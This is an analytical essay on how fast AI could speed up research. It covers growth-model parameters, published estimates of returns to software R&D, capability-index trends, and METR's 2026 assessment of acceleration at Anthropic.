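Jones and Tonetti differ from Davidson and colleagues mainly in how fast they assume automation will proceed. Jones and Tonetti base their pace on American history. In their two calibrations, machines initially take over 1.7 or 4 percent of the remaining tasks each year. At those rates, people's share of tasks would halve in 41 or 17 years. Davidson and colleagues ask what happens once AI does all software research, and base their numbers on recent AI progress.

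The models also differ over where automation happens. With a single kind of output, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, the slowest tasks in any part of the economy limit all research. In a model with separate sectors, software research can speed up first and then speed up research in other sectors. An economy could resemble the second model for several years and then the first, if progress came to depend on factories, clinical trials and other things that software cannot speed up much.

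Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take production bottlenecks. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critique of Jones and Tonetti, Bayesian Investor also disputes their timing, expecting automation to come earlier than in even their fastest scenario and growth to be much faster by 2040 as a result.

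Much faster automation would change the outcome even with σ at 0.3. Suppose people's share of research tasks halved every year instead of every 41 years. Research input would then grow about 2.8-fold a year, as long as the work done by machines grew at least that fast. It would in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, where AI research effort grows fivefold a year. With φ at −2.1, technology would grow about 39 percent a year in steady state.

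After ten years of this, people would do a thousandth of the original tasks. If machines could never learn to do those last tasks, growth would fade back to 1.29 percent a year, and technology would end up about 24 times as high as on its old path. The remaining tasks would therefore limit the speed-up to a level effect, even though it would have looked like a growth effect for the whole decade.

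## How quickly does research get harder?

Most of the worked examples so far have set the spillover exponent, φ, to −2.1. With a different value, the same AI system would have a very different effect. If AI doubles research productivity once and for all, technology ends up 2^(1/(1 − φ)) times as high as it would have been:

| φ | Final level of technology after one doubling of research productivity |
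|---|---|
| −2.1 | 1.25 times |
| 0 | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.8 | 32 times |
| 1 | no final level, because growth is faster for good |

Published estimates of φ run from about −6 to 1.24, which is wider than the table.

For a given steady-state growth rate, a higher φ also means that growth approaches that rate more slowly, because research input must be growing more slowly. Jones calculates that if growth starts at 2 percent a year and the steady state is 1 percent, growth takes 14 years to fall to 1.5 percent when φ is −2, and 203 years when φ is 0.8.

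### Estimates for the whole economy

The figure of −2.1 comes from Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020). They measured new ideas by the growth of American productivity, and research input by spending on research divided by researchers' wages. In their data, productivity growth has been flat or falling since the 1930s, while the number of researchers has multiplied. The pattern is the same in Jones's earlier data.

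Bloom and colleagues then made the same estimate for individual technologies. The number of transistors on a computer chip grew by a steady 35 percent a year from the early 1970s, but by the 2010s it took 18 times as much research to keep up that pace. Research effort therefore grew by roughly 7 percent a year. Dividing 7 by 35 gives 1 − φ = 0.2, so φ is 0.8. For corn and soybeans, 1 − φ is around 6 or 7, so φ is about −5 to −6. According to Jones, φ was below 1 in essentially every case they studied, and the average was close to the figure for the whole economy.

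Two other estimates suggest the opposite. Almeida and colleagues report that Ang and Madsen (2015) estimated φ at 0.98, using data on 26 countries from 1870 to 2010. Klüppel and Knott (2023) built a direct measure of research productivity from firm data and estimated φ at 1.02 to 1.24. They found no sign that ideas are running out, and pointed to recent inventions such as the internet, GPS and smartphones.

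Klüppel and Knott accept that research productivity in the economy as a whole has fallen. They suspect that firms have become worse at managing research, and that the country does too much research relative to development. In the idea production function, this means that θ fell while φ stayed high. Data on aggregate growth cannot distinguish this explanation from the alternative, that research got harder as the stock of ideas grew. If bad management lowered θ, AI that repaired the damage could raise growth for good, whereas under the alternative the same improvement would raise only the level of technology.

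### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because some economists count ideas by patents and others by productivity. Suppose 1 percent more patents raise productivity by only 0.2 percent. A φ of 0.4 for patents then describes the same economy as a φ of −2 for productivity, because 1 − φ becomes five times as large. Only a φ of 1 is the same in both units.

Patent counts and productivity are both flawed measures of new ideas. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in their survey of methods, *Estimating Idea Production*, that a change in patent law can alter the number of patents without any change in research. Productivity is the growth left over after economists subtract the contributions of capital, schooling and other factors, so it depends on which factors they choose to subtract. If they credit more growth to better use of talent, for example, less is left to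 credit to ideas.

Ang and Madsen also divide research effort by the variety of products, as the rival growth models do, and use population as a stand-in for variety. This adjustment is too small to explain the US record. Between 1950 and the late 1980s, the number of American researchers rose fivefold while the population grew by about 60 percent, so researchers per head roughly tripled. With φ at 0.98 and λ at 1, productivity growth should have roughly tripled too, but it did not rise. Either variety grew much faster than population, or λ is close to zero. In the second case, adding AI researchers would do little for growth even though φ is near 1.

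Estimates of φ also depend on the quality of researchers. Erdil and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu (2023), who argue that researchers who join as the sector expands may be less productive than those already there. If so, research input adjusted for quality would have grown more slowly than spending, and φ would be higher. In the worked case, cutting the growth of research input from 4 to 3 percent a year raises φ from −2.1 to −1.3. But φ would reach 1 only if falling quality cancelled the entire increase in research. A φ below 1 is therefore still better supported, though the estimate of −2.1 is too uncertain to justify the decimal place.

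### Why steady growth reveals only r

Any single value of φ, including −2.1, is open to doubt because it depends on the value assumed for λ. When technology grows at a constant rate, dividing that rate by the growth rate of research input gives only the ratio r = λ/(1 − φ), and infinitely many pairs of λ and φ give the same r. Bloom and colleagues' data imply an r of about 0.32, which makes φ equal to −2.1 only if λ is 1.

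| λ | φ, if r is 0.32 | Technology after research productivity doubles | Technology after research input doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.1 | 1.25 times | 1.25 times |
| 0.75 | −1.3 | 1.35 times | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | −0.55 | 1.56 times | 1.25 times |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 3.1 times | 1.25 times |

Calculating the final gain requires only r if we treat AI as additional researchers, but it also requires φ if we treat AI as higher research productivity. In the second case, the gain varies a great deal with φ.

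Sudden changes in research input could make it possible to estimate the exponents λ and φ separately. If input doubled overnight, growth would immediately be 2^λ times as fast, and we could estimate φ from how quickly growth then slowed. But research input has mostly risen smoothly, and the records are poor. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research input explains progress significantly better than assuming that research effort makes no difference (λ = 0).

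Economists therefore use other evidence. Erdil and colleagues cite two reviews that pool many earlier estimates. One found that a larger stock of ideas brings only weakly diminishing returns, and the other found fairly strongly diminishing returns to research input. These findings fit the bottom row of the table better than the top. Besiroglu and colleagues surveyed the literature themselves and took from it a φ of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.4 on researchers' work. Each value may be reasonable on its own, but together they make r 0.8, so research input growing by 4 percent a year would raise technology by 3.2 percent a year, far faster than American productivity has grown.

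### Estimates for AI software

The most important value of r for AI software is 1, above which progress accelerates on fixed hardware once AI does all the research. Software can improve several-fold in a few years, so it offers more change to measure than the whole economy does, but the data cover a much shorter period.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that frequent data on software progress are rare, but computer chess has unusually good records. Between 2013 and 2024, updates to Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, let it reach the same playing strength with less computing. Erdil and colleagues fitted the idea production function to this kind of progress, using methods that allow for random jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish adopted neural networks. They estimate that r for chess is below 1.

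Most estimates for AI itself are higher. Eth and Davidson compared how quickly software improved in several fields with how quickly the number of researchers grew. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, relied on the field of computer vision. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers in each field as a stand-in for the number of researchers.

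The newest estimate, from October 2026, is in Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Tadepalli measures how quickly the computing needed to run AI at a given standard falls, because that determines how many AI researchers a lab can run. The main evidence is the falling price of matching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, which implies a 3.2-fold efficiency gain each year after removing the effect of better chips. Tadepalli averages this with three measures based on training, then divides the result by the growth of staff at leading labs, about 2.4-fold a year.

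| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
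| Tadepalli | AI at a fixed standard | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The estimates are also not fully independent, because several use the same measurements of software progress.

### Whose research counts as input?

The choice of research input can affect the estimate of r more than the statistics do. Tadepalli puts efficiency growth at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year. Dividing that by the growth rate of staff at leading labs, 0.86, gives the central estimate of r, 1.07. But research and engineering staff across the AI sector have grown by only about 23 percent a year, a continuous rate of 0.21, which would give an r of 4.4. Including computing power for experiments raises input growth to about 1.15 and lowers r to 0.8.

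None of these is obviously right. Labs use ideas from universities and from other fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a technique used in today's language models that owes much to computer vision research. Counting only lab staff leaves out people who contributed, and if their number grew more slowly than the number of lab staff, the true r is higher than that count suggests.

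Timing also distorts the ratio. Tadepalli's staff figures start in late 2022, while some of the efficiency data go back to 2012. If research input has only recently started to grow faster, software progress will not have fully responded yet, so r will look too low. In newer data, r may instead look too high, because AI systems now do a growing share of the labs' research and counting staff understates how fast research input is growing.

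Chan and colleagues list further problems. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run. Counting these would raise r. Most estimates also measure how efficiently labs train AI, not how efficiently they run it, and nobody knows whether r is similar for the two.

### What r leaves out

A forecaster who knew r precisely still could not work out how fast software progress accelerates, because that depends on the separate values of λ and 1 − φ. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get a λ of 1.40 and a 1 − φ of 1.01. With these values, if software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months. But a λ above 1 is hard to reconcile with crowding, and it probably reflects how poorly the data separate the two exponents.

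With r unchanged, the same tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about four and a half years if λ is 0.4, the value behind a default setting in *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation. *GATE* calculates 1 − φ as 0.32 from an r of 1.25 and a λ of 0.4. This is sensible when the data identify only the ratio r, but it means φ depends on the choice of λ.

The estimates also assume that a growing AI workforce can drive research without more computing power for experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of labs' research spending. If experiments contribute the same share of research output and cannot increase on fixed hardware, the effective r is only a third as large. The central estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and every other central estimate in the table also drops well below 1. This adjustment is too large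 if better software allows useful experiments to run on less computing power, as Eth and Davidson expect.

People may also continue to do some of the research, so Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining tasks quickly enough. The estimate uses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate. Tadepalli credits less than half of the growth in task length to software and estimates the returns from this automation at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The threshold is again 1. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too poor to estimate that. Knowing the pace of efficiency gains would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs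 together.

### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Computing power grew enormously during the years these estimates cover, and some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is the clearest example. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) compared it with the LSTM, an older design, and found that it needed about 1/6 as much computing for the same result in a tiny training run of 10^15 operations, and 1/28 as much at 10^17 operations. They extrapolate that it needed about 1/90 as much at the scale at which researchers introduced it in 2017.

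Software progress can look faster when computing power is growing than it would on fixed hardware. In the projections in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025 if the comparison includes the growth in computing power, but only 155 times as efficient in training runs held at 10^18 operations. That is a doubling about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 months in the second. If research input grew equally fast in both cases, the estimate of r for language models would fall by about half, from 1.89 to 0.96.

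The true share of such algorithms could be larger. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of a model at a time, as a twofold gain at any scale, but Forethought cites later work that finds larger gains that keep rising with scale. The evidence is thin because few researchers can afford large tests. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes experiments that left out a full mixture-of-experts model for lack of computing power.

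However, holding training runs at 10^18 operations is a very strict test. The largest runs now use around 10^26, and in a software explosion labs would keep the hardware they had at the start. A new algorithm would immediately bring whatever benefit it has at that scale. Labs would miss only the gain from increasing computing power further after the discovery.

Davidson (2026) uses this point in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* to argue that the bias is probably small. Davidson guesses that labs compare each new model with recent algorithms, which leaves little time for computing power to grow. In an invented example, a lab trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would need 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the lab reports a gain of about 3.3 times. To remove the bias, it should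 test the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that result, the gain is 2.5 times.

This correction removes about a quarter of the progress on a log scale, which is the scale that matters for r. An r of 1.89 would fall to 1.44 and stay above the threshold of 1, but an r of 1.26 would fall below it, to 0.96. Davidson's argument also applies to the labs' own yearly comparisons, but many published estimates of r use data spanning a decade, in which computing power had far longer to inflate old discoveries. Davidson asks labs to publish results for new algorithms at the previous year's scale, which would allow a direct correction.

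Scale can also bias estimates of r downward. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* points out that algorithms that are good for a small model may be bad for a larger one. Researchers who keep scaling up must replace those algorithms just to maintain the same efficiency, which they would not have to do on fixed hardware. Forethought adds that larger training runs may open up new, unexplored kinds of improvement. An intelligence explosion that began at a very large scale might yield more of them than past experience suggests.

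### What range can a forecaster defend?

Ideas have added about 1 percent a year to productivity across the American economy. If research input grew by between 2 and 5 percent a year, r is between 0.2 and 0.5, and one third is a reasonable central value. With r at one third, φ is −2 if λ is 1 and 0.4 if λ is 0.2. A permanent doubling of research productivity would then raise the long-run level of technology to between 1.26 and 3.2 times what it would otherwise be. A φ of 1 deserves some weight because of the estimates by Ang and Madsen and by Klüppel and Knott, but it should not be the main case.

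A forecast for a single technology should use data from that field, because an average across fields can be far from the value for any one of them. With λ at 1, r is about 5 for computer chips and about 0.15 for corn and soybeans.

For AI software, an r between 0.4 and 2 is defensible, with a central value close to 1. This range is slightly lower than Tadepalli's, to allow for algorithms that help only at large scale, and close to Eth and Davidson's best guess of 0.5 to 2. It applies to a workforce that does not have to wait for experiments. If experiments on fixed hardware have two thirds of the weight, even an r of 2 is effectively 0.67, and software progress slows.

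## Does the record of AI progress show a jump or a steeper trend?

Published estimates of r for AI software lie on both sides of 1, so they don't settle whether faster AI research would last. Test scores are more direct evidence. AI companies release new models every few months, and researchers have placed hundreds of them on common scales.

### How to read a capability index

Most benchmarks cover only a short stretch of AI progress, because early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right. A capability index such as Epoch AI's ECI combines many benchmarks into one longer scale. It statistically estimates an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each benchmark, so that the gap between the two predicts how often the model succeeds. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025,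 scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful because the zero point is arbitrary, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent better.

If C is the computing power used to train a model, its score is roughly

index = constant + s × ln(A × C)

where s converts the logarithm into points. The slope over time is then

points per year = s × (growth rate of A + growth rate of C)

A discovery that doubles the efficiency of AI software adds the same number of points to the index whenever it comes. If nothing else changes, the index then continues on a higher line with the same slope, which is a level effect. A steeper slope means that A or C is growing faster, but if the cause is a one-time boost to research productivity, the faster growth fades.

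Because the index includes computing power, a change in its slope understates the change in software progress. Suppose the index rises by 15 points a year, half from software and half from computing power. If the slope increases to 29 points a year while computing power grows as before, software's contribution rises from 7.5 to 21.5 points a year, so software is improving almost three times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly estimates that software progress would have to speed up by a factor of perhaps 2.5 to 3 to double the overall pace.

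The logarithm is only a rule of thumb, and other scales have their own distortions. METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates how hard 228 tasks are for 26 AI systems and finds that, between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. An AI that improved steadily would get through the easy range quickly and then seem to slow down, even if the pace of research had not changed.

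### Epoch AI's search for a bend

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, looks for a change of pace in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code under tight restrictions. It fits eight curves to each:

- a single straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others
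- a line with at most one bend
- five curves that steepen smoothly, the most extreme of which reaches infinity at a finite date

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. The first, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024.

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI scored the curves on how well they predicted data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured its prediction error on later ones, then added one more model to the fit and repeated. The main score was the average error over the following six months. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a company that releases models more often can appear to progress faster. The main conclusions held in all four.

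For three of the measures, the two separate lines fit best overall. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. On any one measure, though, several smoothly steepening curves fit about as well, so the test shows an acceleration but not its exact form.

Epoch AI updated the ECI part in September 2026. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others. The fitted line for reasoning models began 4.7 points above the older line in September 2024, a jump equal to almost nine months of progress at the old pace. By June 2026, the lead over an extension of the old line had grown to about 18 points. Roughly a quarter of that lead came from the jump and the rest from the steeper slope.

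Of the four measures, only WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. On this benchmark, models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained models for such conditions, but have put great effort into programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The other three measures come mostly from those two fields, so progress elsewhere may have accelerated less. WeirdML V2 is also weak evidence, because it has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect.

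None of the eight curves has a slope that can rise and then fall back to its old value, so the analysis could find a bend but did not test whether the faster growth was fading. The September update gives slight evidence that it was not, since the reasoning line still fitted well after 21 months. But by then labs had added several generations of models and far more computing power, so the straight line does not show what the original change in training would have done by itself.

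### Two Claude models released nine days apart

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not directly comparable to Epoch AI's. In April 2026, Anthropic published a score for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was well above the trend of its earlier models.

Anthropic measured the change by fitting one line before a chosen date and another after it, then dividing the later slope by the earlier one. The result depended heavily on the date. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. The higher ratio depends almost entirely on a single model, Mythos Preview, whose score was uncertain because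 most available benchmarks had become too easy to measure it precisely. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the new trend would continue.

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which was much closer to the earlier trend. The system card for Opus 4.7 put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend line fitted to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.7 only 1 point above it. The line rises 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend and Opus 4.7 less than one month ahead.

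If research at Anthropic had become much faster overall, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 should both have been well above the trend line, unless Opus 4.7 was too far along to benefit. The gap between them suggests that something specific to Mythos Preview raised its score. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers an unusually large training run a plausible cause, since Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use. Such a run would appear as a jump on the index, because it would bring future gains forward and the company could not keep making increases of that size.

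Todd also thinks Anthropic may have been catching up. An outside conversion put Mythos Preview at about 161 on Epoch AI's public scale, and Todd had heard that even this was slightly too high. Epoch AI's trend for the whole industry was 159.5 that week. So a model can be far ahead of its own company's trend but close to the industry's.

The size of the lead also varies with the kind of task. On an index of cybersecurity benchmarks, Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of a trend that began in early 2025. Todd's best guess is that the AECI contains more programming and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, and that mathematics has more influence on the top scores in the public index.

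### METR's estimate for the year since October 2025

By the autumn, Anthropic had enough newer models for a better test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

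That interval applies to METR's preferred method. Other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall estimate was about twice the earlier rate, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate also drew on evidence that Anthropic did not allow METR to publish. The lowest alternative estimate would mean almost no acceleration, so the public graph supports a steeper slope much more firmly than it supports a ratio of 1.9.

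METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so extra compute should not explain a lasting change in the trend's slope. METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

METR argues against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller change of slope is harder to rule out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) refitted the points on METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matches the data quite well. If the steeper slope begins ten weeks after the jump, to give researchers time to make use of the new model, the ratio is 1.69. These are informal fits to a published graph, made without the underlying data, and they show how much of a 1.9-fold increase in slope a single jump could account for.

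When METR includes models from all developers, the ratio falls to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

In Epoch AI's public list, the measured acceleration for the whole industry depends heavily on which model is used to divide the period. The best score was 136.6 in September 2024, 150.3 in October 2025 and 162.5 in June 2026. Between those three models, progress sped up from 13 to 18 points a year, a ratio of 1.4. But the October model, GPT-5 Pro, scored 2 points below the trend. If the period is divided at GPT-5 instead, which was released two months earlier, progress is 15 points a year both before and after.

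Anthropic's models on the same list do show a bend. Their best score rose by 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025 and by 22 points a year from then until June 2026, a ratio of 1.7. Nearly a third of the later gain came within twelve days, between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. If the series ends at Opus 4.8, the ratio falls to 1.3.

A steeper trend at one company need not mean that the whole field is moving faster. After METR's assessment appeared, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, but the industry's best score did not speed up twice. Anthropic may therefore have made the same gain from large-scale training of reasoning models as OpenAI, a year later. However, reasoning training seems to have brought Anthropic a jump well before its slope steepened. Claude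 3.7 Sonnet, the first Anthropic model that Epoch AI counts as a reasoning model, came out in February 2025 and scored 7.5 points more than the company's best model of four months earlier. Over the next seven months, Anthropic's best score rose by only another 5 points. Still, the company may not have used the method on a large scale until later.

### How long a fading boost looks like a lasting one

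Even if the slope did double, the boost might already be fading. Suppose the index's rise suddenly goes from 15 points a year to 29, about the change on METR's graph. Suppose also that research input keeps doubling every year without any crowding and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that all progress comes from software.

If AI has multiplied research productivity once, the slope falls back towards 15, following the path for a single boost. If AI's contribution keeps growing fast enough to make up for research getting harder, the slope stays at 29. The table shows the points gained since the change.

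| Time since the change | Old trend | Fading boost | Lasting boost | Gap between the two boosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.5 | 12.7 | 14.5 | 2 |
| 1 year | 15 | 23 | 29 | 6 |
| 2 years | 30 | 41 | 58 | 17 |

The fading boost ends up about 14 points above the old trend and parallel to it, so over a long period it would look like a jump. The gaps between the two paths barely change if computing power supplies a third of the original 15 points. Crowding makes the paths harder to tell apart, because the boost then fades more slowly. With λ at 0.5, the gap is 1 point after six months, between 3 and 4 after a year, and 11 after two years.

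Epoch AI's September data indicate the size of the scatter that would hide such gaps. The 13 reasoning models that set a new record all scored within 2.2 points of the trend. The newest models' scores are also uncertain by around 3 points in either direction. Taking both into account, Epoch AI calculated that a record-setting model in June 2026 had a 90 percent chance of scoring between 3 points below the trend and 5 points above it.

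A gap of 2 points after six months would be too small to distinguish from that scatter, so a contest based on six-month forecasts, like Epoch AI's, could hardly show which of the two paths is right. A gap of 6 points after a year would put a typical model just outside the range, and a gap of 17 points after two years would be easy to see.

These comparisons assume that the forecaster knows the initial slope. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate both the size of the boost and how fast it is fading from the same few scores. In the table, the fading boost gains 23 points in its first year. A lasting slope of 23 points a year would produce the same gain, and that slope, 1.55 times the old trend, is inside METR's interval.

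Different histories can also produce the same average slope. The next table compares three that each gain 29 points in the first year. The slope stays constant in one, fades after a single boost in another, and rises by 14 points a year in the last, as it might if AI were speeding up research more and more.

| Slope | At the start | After one year | Points gained in the first six months | Points gained in the first year | Points gained in the second year |
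|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 29 | 29 | 14.5 | 29 | 29 |
| Fading | 42 | 22 | 16.7 | 29 | 20 |
| Rising | 22 | 36 | 12.8 | 29 | 43 |

During the first year, the fading path is at most about 2 points above the constant one, and the rising path is at most 2 points below it. Yet the forecasts for the second year range from 20 to 43 points. dprkay guesses that the pace was around 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached about twice the old one only recently, which resembles the rising path. METR's graph is not enough to confirm or rule out this guess.

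More models would help less than the same number of independent models would, because their errors are related. Companies often test them on the same benchmarks, and few benchmarks are hard enough for the newest models. According to dprkay, two of the unreleased versions on METR's graph appear to be alternative checkpoints of models that Anthropic released, so they add little independent evidence. dprkay also suspects that indices of this kind tend to produce straight lines, because developers design new benchmarks in response to what models can already do.

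Direct measurements of software progress would avoid some of these problems, because they separate A from computing power. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, but the company redacted them, along with most of the other evidence METR found most informative.

A second year at 29 points would be strong evidence against a single boost that fades this quickly, but it would not prove a growth effect. Labs keep releasing better AI tools to their own researchers, and each release can add a new boost while the previous one is fading, as happened with American growth after 1950.

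## Can AI research at the leading labs stay twice as fast?

Researchers will need at least another year of test scores to tell a fading boost from a lasting one. A lab's own records could show sooner what made research faster and whether that cause is still growing. METR saw some of those records at Anthropic in 2026.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the study from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny, they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and midway through the study it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

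Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the added speed, not 80 percent of the research itself. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

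Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. Brinsa reports that one researcher said people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic credited the advances behind Claude Mythos Preview to human research. The 80 percent figure describes the autumn of 2026, a year after the faster trend began.

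How long AI research can stay twice as fast depends on what sped it up. A round of hiring or a new training method speeds up research once, and the effect fades as ideas get harder to find. AI could speed up research by more with each new model.

METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months. Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that METR is not confident about this and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

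Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it said the details it removed could help other developers go faster. Besides the estimates of algorithmic progress, it removed key intermediate measures and information on bottlenecks and forecasts, which a forecaster would need to tell whether software progress is already slowing. But publishing them might not settle the question. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

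### How much faster do the researchers have to be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra calculates the size of that speedup. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted parts.

Training compute did not start growing faster, so software has to provide all of the additional progress. It must improve 2.5 times as fast as before if it used to supply two thirds of the total progress, or 3 times as fast if it supplied half. Cotra widens this range to between two and three times because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

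Software progress depends in turn on researchers and on computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas formula in which the two are equally important:

research input = (labour uplift × staff)^½ × (computing power for experiments)^½

Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the work staff get done. Research input rises with the square root of labour uplift, so doubling research input takes an uplift of four, and tripling it takes nine.

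The range of four to nine depends heavily on the weights. If labour had a weight of 0.55, the range would be 3.5 to 7.4. Ho and Whitfill attribute two thirds of research spending to computing power. If labour's weight were the remaining third, the range would be 8 to 27. If researchers cannot replace experiments as easily as a Cobb-Douglas formula assumes, even a very large uplift might not be enough.

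The last step accounts for new ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic has been moving quickly for months and has used up easy discoveries faster than it otherwise would have, so keeping the same pace now takes more work than at the start. Cotra's rough guess is that the necessary uplift today is about ten.

A tenfold uplift speeds up research more than having ten times as many researchers would, because they would duplicate some of each other's work. Cotra compares the uplift to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. With a crowding exponent of 0.5, a lab would need a hundred times as many researchers to get the same effect, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it with any number of hires.

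### Why the labour uplift has to keep growing

Before AI helped much, labs kept software progress steady by adding enough staff and computing power each year to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. When software improves twice as fast, that difficulty also grows twice as fast, but the number of staff and the supply of chips still grow at their old rates. The labour uplift from AI therefore has to keep growing for progress to stay twice as fast.

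The idea production function shows how quickly. Suppose software efficiency used to rise 2.5-fold a year, and labour and experiments have equal weight. To keep software improving at twice its old rate, the labour uplift must start at four and then multiply each year by

2.5^(2/r)

where r is the returns to research. The table, which leaves out crowding, shows the result.

| Time since the speed-up | Labour uplift needed if r is 0.5 | If r is 1 | If r is 2 |
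|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 months | 25 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1 year | 156 | 25 | 10 |
| 2 years | 6,100 | 156 | 25 |

If r is 1, keeping software progress twice as fast as before would require an uplift of ten after six months, which matches Cotra's guess. That guess is harder to reconcile with progress three times as fast, which would require an uplift of nine at the start and 56 after six months.

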